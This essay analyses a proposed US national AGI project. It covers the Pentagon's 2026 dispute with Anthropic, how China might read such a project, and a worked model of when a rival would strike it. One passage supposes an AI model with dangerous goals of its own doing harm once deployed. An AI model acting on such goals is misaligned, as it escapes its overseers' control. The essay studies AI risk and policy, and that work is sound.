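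On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court applied a 2018 procurement law that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, that difference explains how both rulings can stand. The majority held that the Pentagon didn't have to show bad intent, and that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law required malice too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it can't enforce Hegseth's ban on all business between its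 contractors and Anthropic.

The judges in the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Training models to refuse some requests is one of the main ways developers make them safer. If the Pentagon can treat a trained refusal as a security risk, a company that wants defence work has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the same reading against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

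On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The court had not decided on the request by late November.

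The government kept using Anthropic's models during its dispute with the company. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used them in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. By November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

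Anthropic had feared that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it nevertheless raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest sum from any stock market listing. The court in California had blocked the widest measures by then. But Anthropic could also afford to refuse the Pentagon because most of its business didn't depend on it. An AGI project funded entirely by defence appropriations would have no other customers to fall back on.

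### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it would keep control of which models it deployed, which would let it hold back a model it thought unsafe. Anthropic had wanted a different safeguard, a ban on certain uses of a model the military already had.

OpenAI's safeguard is arguably the more useful one against loss of control. A model with dangerous goals of its own could do harm in a logistics office as well as in a weapon, and the best protection is not to deploy it. But once OpenAI has handed over a model, this safeguard does nothing to stop the military from misusing it. In a memo to his staff that reached the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just gained a customer that his company had lost.

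OpenAI's control also depends on its willingness to say no. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He might also see it as a veto if a company withheld its best model on safety grounds. In a national AGI project, the government would decide which models to deploy, unless Congress gave the decision to an independent board.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

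Four days after losing to the government in the appeals court, Anthropic signed an agreement with it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Still, it concerns how companies check their own work, so it is some evidence that closer ties with the state needn't be only about weapons.

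The Super Intelligence Force has stronger links to national security. Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies and is the president's main adviser on intelligence. He is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and has no background in AI research. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as Emil Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic, now helps coordinate policy towards the whole AI industry.

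Despite its imposing name, the force has modest duties. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the administration doesn't present it as a regulator, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it won't be a research laboratory. The force will also look at how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

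The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which will be its main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and is meant to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

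None of this puts an intelligence agency in charge of AI development. The force's known link to the agencies is Clayton, who leads the force while still running his office. His chairmanship may still matter because he will shape the advice the president gets. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "The risk of not being first is high." He may be right, but an official who starts from that risk is likely to accept more danger from the technology itself, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. None of the four members heads an agency whose main job is to test AI models for safety.

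### Inferences for a national project

Opponents of a national AGI project can fairly say that the Pentagon behaved as they would have predicted. It demanded to use a model it didn't own for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic warned that the model wasn't ready for one of those uses, Hegseth publicly dismissed the company's position as "Silicon Valley ideology". Anthropic could refuse, publish its reasons and sue, but engineers in a government project could do much less, and the agency in charge wouldn't need to threaten a supplier. The dispute makes it more plausible that a military agency with a large role in AGI development would use that role to set priorities.

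Supporters of a project can reply that all this happened without nationalization. Private development did not keep AI models out of war, and Claude was reportedly used in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in January 2026. Competition also helped the Pentagon, because Hegseth could threaten to take his business to companies that had raised no objections. A single project would have no such competitors, and Congress could limit its military use by law, so the Pentagon couldn't escape the limits by changing suppliers. A government project should therefore be compared with companies that already work for the military, and the difference in military use may be smaller than opponents assume.

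The dispute provides much less evidence about whether a military sponsor would neglect research on controlling AI. Nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to do less alignment research or to skip tests. The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new version of Claude themselves before the military used it. But the Pentagon was buying finished models and had little say in how Anthropic developed them, so it had few opportunities to put speed ahead of safety during development. Its good record is therefore weak evidence of how it would run its own project.

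The appeals court's view of training is the main exception. Suppose a project's engineers had trained a model to stop and ask for human approval whenever it was unsure of an order. A safety researcher would want to keep that behaviour, but a commander might see it as the kind of unreliability that Michael complained about. A company can insist on keeping it and lose the contract, as Anthropic did over its terms of use. In a military project, the engineers would answer to the same superiors as the commander, and those superiors could order them to remove it.

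## Why a rival could read the project as a bid for dominance

Suppose a country that fears invasion buys 500 tanks to defend its border. Its generals have no plan to attack anyone, but tanks can cross a border as well as guard it. The neighbouring country can't be sure what the generals intend, so it buys 600 tanks of its own. This seems to confirm the first country's fears, and both countries are now poorer and less safe than before. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe.

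The dilemma is severe when the same weapon can be used for attack and defence and whoever strikes first has a large advantage. AGI could meet both conditions. An AI that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them could also find flaws in Chinese software. Military AI could also unsettle nuclear deterrence, as Qi Haotian describes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing. A weaker nuclear power relies on keeping enough missiles safe to strike back after an attack. If AI helped the stronger side find and destroy those missiles, the weaker side might feel that it had to launch them before it lost them.

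Qi thinks "security dilemma" is too simple a description of the US and China, because both hope AI will change things in their favour, not just protect what they have. In the story of the tanks, by contrast, the neighbour mistakes a frightened country for an aggressive one, and better communication might help. But Aschenbrenner's plan ends with the US enforcing a nonproliferation regime on everyone else, so a Chinese official who called that a bid for dominance would be right.

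### What a rival could see

Barnett and Scher list ways for Washington to measure China's progress in AI, and Chinese intelligence could use most of them on the US. Analysts can count data centres and chips. They may be able to detect a large training run from the load on the local power grid, though Barnett and Scher leave this open. They can also follow individual researchers and notice who has stopped publishing, so moving Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers to a secure site would be hard to hide.

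An analyst in Beijing would learn less from the size of a project's budget than from who was paying, for what declared purpose, and whether the Pentagon had given the work its top priority rating. According to Barnett and Scher, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of US GDP in their peak years. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion a year. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion.

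None of this shows how capable the AI is. Chips and electricity limit the size of a training run, but a better training method gets more out of the same chips. Even a rival that stole the model might not learn everything it can do. Barnett and Scher note that developers can lock a model's abilities behind a password, and that nobody knows how to establish the most a model can do. A guest essay in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that reliable observation is harder than proponents of deterrence by sabotage acknowledge. This uncertainty needn't calm anyone, because an intelligence officer who can't rule out that a rival is close to superintelligence has good reason to tell his superiors so.

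A rival also can't learn much about a project's intent from its buildings. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and leave radiological traces. AGI needs chips, electricity and expertise, and dozens of places around the world have all three. Katzke and Futerman, however, expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which is one reason they think inspectors could verify a ban. That might be true of a project on its own guarded site, but it fits today's industry badly, because companies sell much the same models to banks and to the military.

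Officials who can't infer a rival's aims from its hardware look for other signs. Beall, who was working at the Pentagon at the time, recalls seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during Xi's 2018 New Year speech. He says the department's leaders took it as "a very clear sign" of the stakes. If Pentagon leaders read that much into a book, analysts in Beijing are unlikely to overlook a recommendation to Congress.

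### What advocates have said

Those analysts can cite many statements by advocates of an American lead. Aschenbrenner predicts that states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In October 2024 Amodei called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman argue that such remarks give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry about their security.

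Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines the outcome that China would fear from American superintelligence as either the removal of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. The Soviet Union suffered both in 1991, when its communist party lost power and the country broke up. Most American readers think of 1991 as the year the Cold War ended peacefully, but Beijing also remembers it for the Soviet collapse. Three months after Delaney's essay, Amodei wrote in a post about DeepSeek that a temporary American lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which comes close to the definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

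The Commission's supporters used a similar argument. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) quotes the claim that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could "rupture the balance of power" and make war between great powers more likely. Both describe the same shift, which is attractive only to the country that gains from it.

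A well-informed analyst would discount much of this talk. Aschenbrenner held no office. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter article, notes that "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the Commission's 800-page report, and suggests that some commissioners may have added the recommendation to test reactions. Katzke and Futerman thought in December 2024 that most US policymakers wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. But the president signed the Genesis order, which describes a race for "global technology dominance". A Chinese reader could also quote either half of a speech in which Beall said that America must "dominate" and that it probably needs a "grand bargain" with China, because nobody can win the AGI race.

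Such statements suggest what some influential Americans would want to do with superintelligence, though they are poor evidence of what the US government is doing now. A rival can't check those intentions by counting chips.

### How Chinese writers have reacted

Chinese officials don't appear to have responded publicly to the Commission's proposal or to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Chinese scholars and military writers have said more about American AI policy, but their government may not share their views.

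The Genesis Mission impressed some Chinese scholars. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, took the rhetoric of the executive order that launched it at face value and called the mission "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project".

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University who contributed to the Tsinghua collection, writes that Washington has been systematically laying the groundwork for AGI since a 2016 White House report, and that Genesis is one of the latest steps. He also describes Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced on 21 January 2025, as the cornerstone of an executive order from the same month. But President Biden had signed that order a week before the announcement, and Stargate was not part of it. Lu does not seem to be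 trying to alarm anyone, but he treats the policies of three presidents and the plans of a private company as a single American AGI strategy.

Lu's essay is good evidence that foreign experts could see an AGI project where none exists, but it is no evidence that one would frighten them. Lu writes that companies do most of the technical work in the US, and he calls both countries' approaches rational. Other commentators rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post called it "misleading", and a commentary on the website China-US Focus argued that no country can monopolize technology any more. A government that believed this would have little reason to attack an American project, because it wouldn't expect the project to bring lasting dominance.

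Military writers are gloomier. Two months after the Commission's report, the Chinese army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a full-page article by two scholars at China's National Defense University. Hu has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the army's first large computer war-gaming system. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would favour attackers so much that the best defence would be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas. They also warn that armies have so little practical experience with AGI that they could easily overestimate an enemy's abilities. They end by urging readers to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

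Rong and Hu write about war between armies that use AGI, and they don't discuss an American project or suggest attacking one. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up, since Chinese military writers have turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the army sees fitting AI into its existing operations as the key to its plans.

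In the academic literature on strategy, Liu and Li (2024) predict in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* that other states will follow the US in adopting military AI and that competition between great powers will sharpen. Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that Washington is putting AI into its weapons to preserve its hegemony, and that this could provoke preemptive nuclear strikes in a crisis. But they advise China to strengthen its own AI-equipped forces, work for international rules and look for ways to cooperate with the US.

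Washington has drawn similar conclusions about Beijing. Xiao writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" and the overseas infrastructure programme known as the Belt and Road Initiative led American policymakers to fear a challenge to US leadership. The US responded with tariffs and export controls. A government can therefore see a rival's programme as a bid for dominance and still respond with economic measures, though neither Chinese programme threatened anything as sudden as superintelligence.

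### Beijing's own priorities

If Chinese leaders don't believe AGI is coming soon, or that it would be decisive, they have no reason to attack a project to build it. Most of the public evidence suggests they care more about using today's AI. The "AI Plus" plan sets a target for AI to reach 90% of the economy by 2030, which Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, expects China to miss. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke points out that the plan never mentions AGI. He says the government understands AGI's importance but puts more weight on adoption.

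China's top leaders have sent the same message. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reports that the official line at an April 2025 Politburo study session was to "maintain an application-oriented approach". Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the new five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 best language models on one index. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal was not AGI.

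Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disputes this, citing local AGI schemes that began in 2020 and Shanghai's official list of AGI subfields. But the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, and the translator of Rong and Hu thinks that most of Jamestown's evidence fits this less ambitious meaning. Rong and Hu themselves switch to the English letters "AGI", which removes the ambiguity. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a conversation between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic cites a *People's Daily* article that explained the term as AI able to do multiple tasks. The believer replies that Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper in February 2025 that AI was already moving beyond its "weak" stage.

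China's talk of applications could also be meant to hide an AGI programme. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here*, can't rule this out but thinks applications are probably the Party's real priority, because the plan directs scarce chips, money and talent towards them. This is stronger evidence than speeches, since chips being used in factories aren't training frontier models. But it covers only the civilian economy, and outside researchers can see almost nothing of China's defence sector.

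A government may also fear a technology that it isn't trying to build. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. He expects Chinese awareness of this danger to grow as AI improves, but he notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Their doubts make an attack less likely for now, but could also cause China to notice the danger late, with little time left to catch up.

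### Racing or sabotage

Barnett and Scher write that a US national project "will likely alarm other nations", especially if its own leaders call it a Manhattan Project. They expect that China might then enter the race or try to deter the US, for instance by threatening sabotage. If China raced, both countries would have less time for safety work, which supports Tegmark's objection to racing. But the objection that a project would provoke attack depends on sabotage, or at least a credible threat of it, so evidence that a project would alarm Beijing isn't enough to establish it.

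Beijing's choice would depend largely on whether it thought it could keep up. Delaney suggests that China may believe it can follow closely behind, particularly if it can keep stealing American models. The US would then never gain a decisive lead, and China would have no need to attack. The main obstacle to keeping up is computing power. A stolen model is less useful to a country that can run only a few copies of it. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, acknowledged in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

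Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival has less reason to go to war over the race if it believes it can win, but in that case advocates of a project can't be sure that the US would win. If the US had the clear lead that Aschenbrenner wants, China would gain less by racing and more by sabotage. Export controls on chips, which help preserve the lead, have the same effect. Russia is already in this position, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

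China's actions so far look more like racing. On 23 December 2025, a month after Trump signed the Genesis order, China launched an AI system that does scientific research on the national supercomputing network, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). But Chinese engineers could hardly have built the system in a month, so Genesis probably didn't prompt it. Genesis also isn't a bid for superintelligence, so the episode is weak evidence of how China would respond to one.

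China could also sabotage American AI while racing ahead with its own, but Delaney expects that the US would probably escalate in response. He thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to sabotage American AI would also be willing to limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. The two governments could also bargain before anyone attacks, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI.

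Delaney gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected to be disempowered, would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. Multiplied by his 70%, that gives about a 42% chance of such action. This is one researcher's guess, and it isn't the chance of a war, because the actions he lists range from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes and he considers the milder ones much more likely.

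### Hiding the project

Secrecy would keep a project from provoking rivals, but Katzke and Futerman think it is probably impossible on the scale required. Attempts at secrecy also leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. AI researchers publish far more than physicists did then, so their silence would be even easier to notice.

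A rival that discovered a hidden project might be more alarmed than if Washington had announced it. The secrecy would suggest that the Americans had something to hide. The rival wouldn't know how long the work had been under way, so it would have to consider that the project might be nearly finished. If American officials had denied that the project existed, the rival would have little reason to believe their later promises about how they would use it.

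Something similar happened in 1962, after Soviet officials had assured President Kennedy that they would put no offensive missiles in Cuba. When an American spy plane photographed the missiles, Kennedy told the public about a "secret, swift, and extraordinary buildup" and ordered a naval blockade. The US had openly stationed comparable missiles in Turkey, and Moscow had protested but had not responded with a blockade. Kennedy would have objected to missiles in Cuba anyway, so we can't tell from this one case how much of the crisis was due to the secrecy.

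An open project could also alarm rivals. If it published its budget and progress while its leaders talked of complete dominance, it would confirm a rival's fears. But Washington could at least invite inspectors to an open project or explain its purpose, which it couldn't do for a project it denied having.

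## When a rival would attack rather than wait

Even a frightened government will attack only if it thinks attacking would leave it better off than waiting. War harms even the winner, so two governments that can foresee the result should prefer to agree on it without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fight anyway. One cause is that each side has secrets and a reason to bluff. Another, called the commitment problem, is that even two governments with no secrets from each other may fight if one is growing stronger and can't bind itself not to use its strength later.

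Suppose two equally strong countries share a valley, and both know that in five years one of them will be able to seize all of it. The rising country would promise to go on sharing, because it doesn't want a war while the odds are even. But in five years nobody could make it keep the promise, so the other country may decide to fight while it still has an even chance, even though neither government has misread the other.

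Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006 that whether a country attacks a rising rival depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift in power. The rising country can offer concessions to keep the peace, but only from what it has today. If the balance shifts slowly, a small concession each year makes up for that year's loss. But no offer is large enough if its rival stands to lose more than the rising country could hand over now. A superintelligence that brought lasting dominance within a year or two would be an extreme case.

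### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate the rival's decision. The rival values its present position at 1, but would value it at only 0.1 if the project gave its owner dominance. It puts the probability of that dominance at p. A strike would have a 0.6 probability of stopping the project and would bring the rival a loss of 0.25, including the risk of escalation.

If the rival waits, it can expect 1 − 0.9p. A strike cuts the chance of domination from p to 0.4p but costs 0.25, so it leaves the rival with 1 − 0.36p − 0.25. Striking is better if

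0.6 × p × 0.9 > 0.25

which requires p to be above about 0.46. At p = 0.3, the rival expects 0.73 from waiting and 0.64 from striking, so it waits. At p = 0.6, it expects 0.46 from waiting and 0.53 from striking, so it strikes, even though it expects to end up with barely half of what it has now.

The rival would never attack if it believed an American promise to leave it 0.6 of its position under American dominance. It would then have only 0.4 to lose, and a strike would save it at most 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is less than it would lose by carrying out the strike. Washington might think such a promise well worth making, but it could break the promise once it had superintelligence.

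Declaring a national project could raise p, which the rival calculates by multiplying the chance that the US builds superintelligence well ahead of everyone else by the chance that this would give Washington dominance. While companies compete, the rival might estimate these chances at 0.6 and 0.5, which makes p 0.30. If the government then gave the work huge sums and first claim on chips, the rival might raise the first estimate to 0.7.

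Its estimate that superintelligence would bring dominance might also rise to 0.7, because the state would now direct the AI. Karl Mueller of RAND, a US research institute, suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use AGI built by an American company. A national project would weaken that doubt. With both estimates at 0.7, p is 0.49, just over the threshold. But if the rival expected officials to run the project badly, it might think an early American superintelligence less likely, and p would fall.

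The example assumes that a successful strike ends the project for good. A strike would more probably delay it, because the owner could rebuild its data centres and would still have most of its researchers. Suppose a successful strike removes only half of the danger, because the rival has an even chance of using the extra time to catch up or reach a bargain. This halves the benefit of striking, so p must now exceed 0.93 for attacking to be better than waiting. If a successful strike removed less than about 46% of the danger, waiting would be better even for a rival that was certain of being dominated. The owner would also be angrier after an attack, and might leave the rival with less than 0.1 when it finished the project.

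Quieter attacks look better. Suppose cyber sabotage has only a 0.3 chance of stopping the project but lowers the rival's payoff by just 0.05, because the victim may never find out who did it. Sabotage is then better than waiting whenever p is above 0.19, and better than the missile strike until p reaches 0.74.

Mueller argues that a country with almost nothing to lose by attacking has little reason to hold back, even if its chance of success is tiny. Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own AI sector to destroy a better one. But he notes that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much.

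A rival can put off the decision to attack and revisit it later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists preventive war among several risks that could arise at many stages of AI development, even long after AGI exists, so a small risk each year could add up to a large one. But a rival that can still strike next year loses little by waiting this year, and the project may fail in the meantime. The rival would do best to wait until almost the last moment it could strike, but it wouldn't know when that was.

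*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. Before then, the effect of uncertainty is hard to predict. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or near the danger is.

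### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that justify racing to superintelligence also justify attacking whoever is winning. They borrow, but don't defend, race advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. These beliefs lead an American official to conclude that China mustn't get there first, and a Chinese official to conclude the same about the US. If China can't win the race, it then has a strong reason to stop the US by force.

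An attack on the US could bring nuclear retaliation, which Katzke and Futerman admit would threaten China as much as American superintelligence would. They reply that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and bet that the US would not risk a nuclear war in response. They note that Russian military planners have suggested limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This makes a limited attack conceivable, but they give little evidence that a Chinese leader would expect the war to stay limited.

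The two officials' positions also differ more than they appear to. Belief in the power of superintelligence raises p, but an attack must also have a good chance of working and bring losses the rival can bear. If the rival's losses from a missile strike exceeded 0.54 in the example, the strike wouldn't be worthwhile even at p = 1. Racing has its own dangers, but it doesn't begin with an act of war against a nuclear power. So someone can consistently believe that the US has reason to race and that China has no good reason to bomb it.

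Better security could make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal the project's research, rivals may keep up and the US will lose some of its lead, but if spies can't, rivals have more reason to use force. Moving the work to a few guarded sites would also let a single strike do more damage, which raises the 0.6 in the example. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, and concentrating it would work against that.

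### Rivals who are unaware, deceived or confident

Katzke and Futerman allow that a project might avoid a serious risk of war if its nuclear-armed rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence would mean, if they were wrong about how far the project had got, or if they thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that none of these exceptions helps the case for racing. Their arguments mostly succeed, but they don't show that a rival would attack.

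Beijing's emphasis on applications suggests that China may not currently grasp the stakes of superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects policymakers to dismiss the danger as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence, and grants that such complacency may make preventive war less likely. Katzke and Futerman answer that if China doesn't understand superintelligence, it isn't racing to build it, so the US needn't race either. This is a good reply to somebody who wants a US project because China already has one, but a weaker reply to somebody who expects China to recognize the stakes later and wants a head start. The project might itself alert China, since each success would be evidence that superintelligence was possible.

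Washington probably couldn't hide the project itself, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it might conceal how capable its AI had become. That deception would be difficult to keep up, because it would have to last until the AI was strong enough to protect the United States, and a single defector could expose it. China might also overestimate the project's progress and attack when it was still years from success.

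A rival that expects to win the race has little reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman object that a rival would have this confidence only if the race were dangerously close, with nearly all AI resources going into building superintelligence and no time left for safety. That is a serious problem for anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, hopes to use part of an American lead to work on safety.

But a rival may wait even if it doesn't expect to win, as long as it finds second place tolerable. Like Delaney, Mueller thinks that China might be content to follow, and that it may expect to use American work better than the Americans do. An attack would then damage the research that China hoped to steal. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the US has no reason to race if second place is tolerable, but in that case China would have no reason to attack either.

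Their assumption that leaders are rational and well informed is also doubtful. Mueller thinks major wars occur largely because clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. In the example, a desperate leader might overrate the 0.6 or refuse to think about the 0.25.

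*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, adds national pride as a factor. Leaders may refuse to trade away any sovereignty even when the world needs them to, or may fear looking unpatriotic if they do. The essay doesn't treat pride as enough to explain a war, but pride could stop two governments from reaching a bargain that would leave both better off.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

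In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what political consequences continued rapid progress towards AGI would have. They develop a framework of variables that make preventive war more or less likely, apply it to AGI, and work through three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

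Delaney's estimate of a 42% chance of Chinese action against American AI includes cyberattacks. It looks far more alarming, but both judgements could be correct if sabotage is fairly likely and war isn't.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They made this claim about preventive war in their May 2025 working paper, then applied it to preventive attacks, a broader category, in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

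If the US had a monopoly on AGI, it would be more likely to attack China than the reverse, to stop China from building its own. One plausible reason is that US leaders would know from experience what AGI could do, whereas a rival that attacked before the US had AGI would be acting on a forecast. American AI might also make the attack more likely to succeed and help limit the retaliation. Aschenbrenner's nonproliferation regime could require such an attack if China refused to comply.

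If Burdette and Demelash are right, people who fear an attack on the project should worry at least as much about what its owner might do after it succeeded. Beijing has reason to worry about this too. If it expected the US to bomb Chinese laboratories later, it would value its future under American dominance even less, which would make an early strike more attractive.

The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI sums up the study's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". According to Mueller, advocates of AGI have claimed it could provide military and cyber power that no other state could resist, protection against even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's political system. A leader who expected all this to arrive quickly, and to stay with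 the country that got it first, would put p close to 1.

This creates what Import AI describes as a trap for people who brief governments on AI. They can tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, which could frighten some into considering an attack, or they can say little and hope that the machines bring stability. The newsletter says most people would immediately choose to inform policymakers, but it leaves the question open.

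Even a leader with a strong motive to attack may be deterred. Mueller observes that hostility between states has always been common but wars between them have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the damage they would do is so obvious. Crippling the American AI industry by force would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, so a Chinese leader would have to plan an attack large enough to risk a nuclear response.

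*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also doubts that China or the US would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But it doesn't rule this out, because the US was prepared to risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Unlike a data centre, though, those missiles were recognizably weapons.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive AGI

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence. If China could still destroy American cities in response to an attack, it wouldn't be defenseless against the United States. Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to take that ability away.

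Fearon points out that nuclear weapons let a country devastate its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the US. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which depends on strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country that is fighting for survival can outbid a strong one with less at stake. Economic growth from AGI, however large, wouldn't change this.

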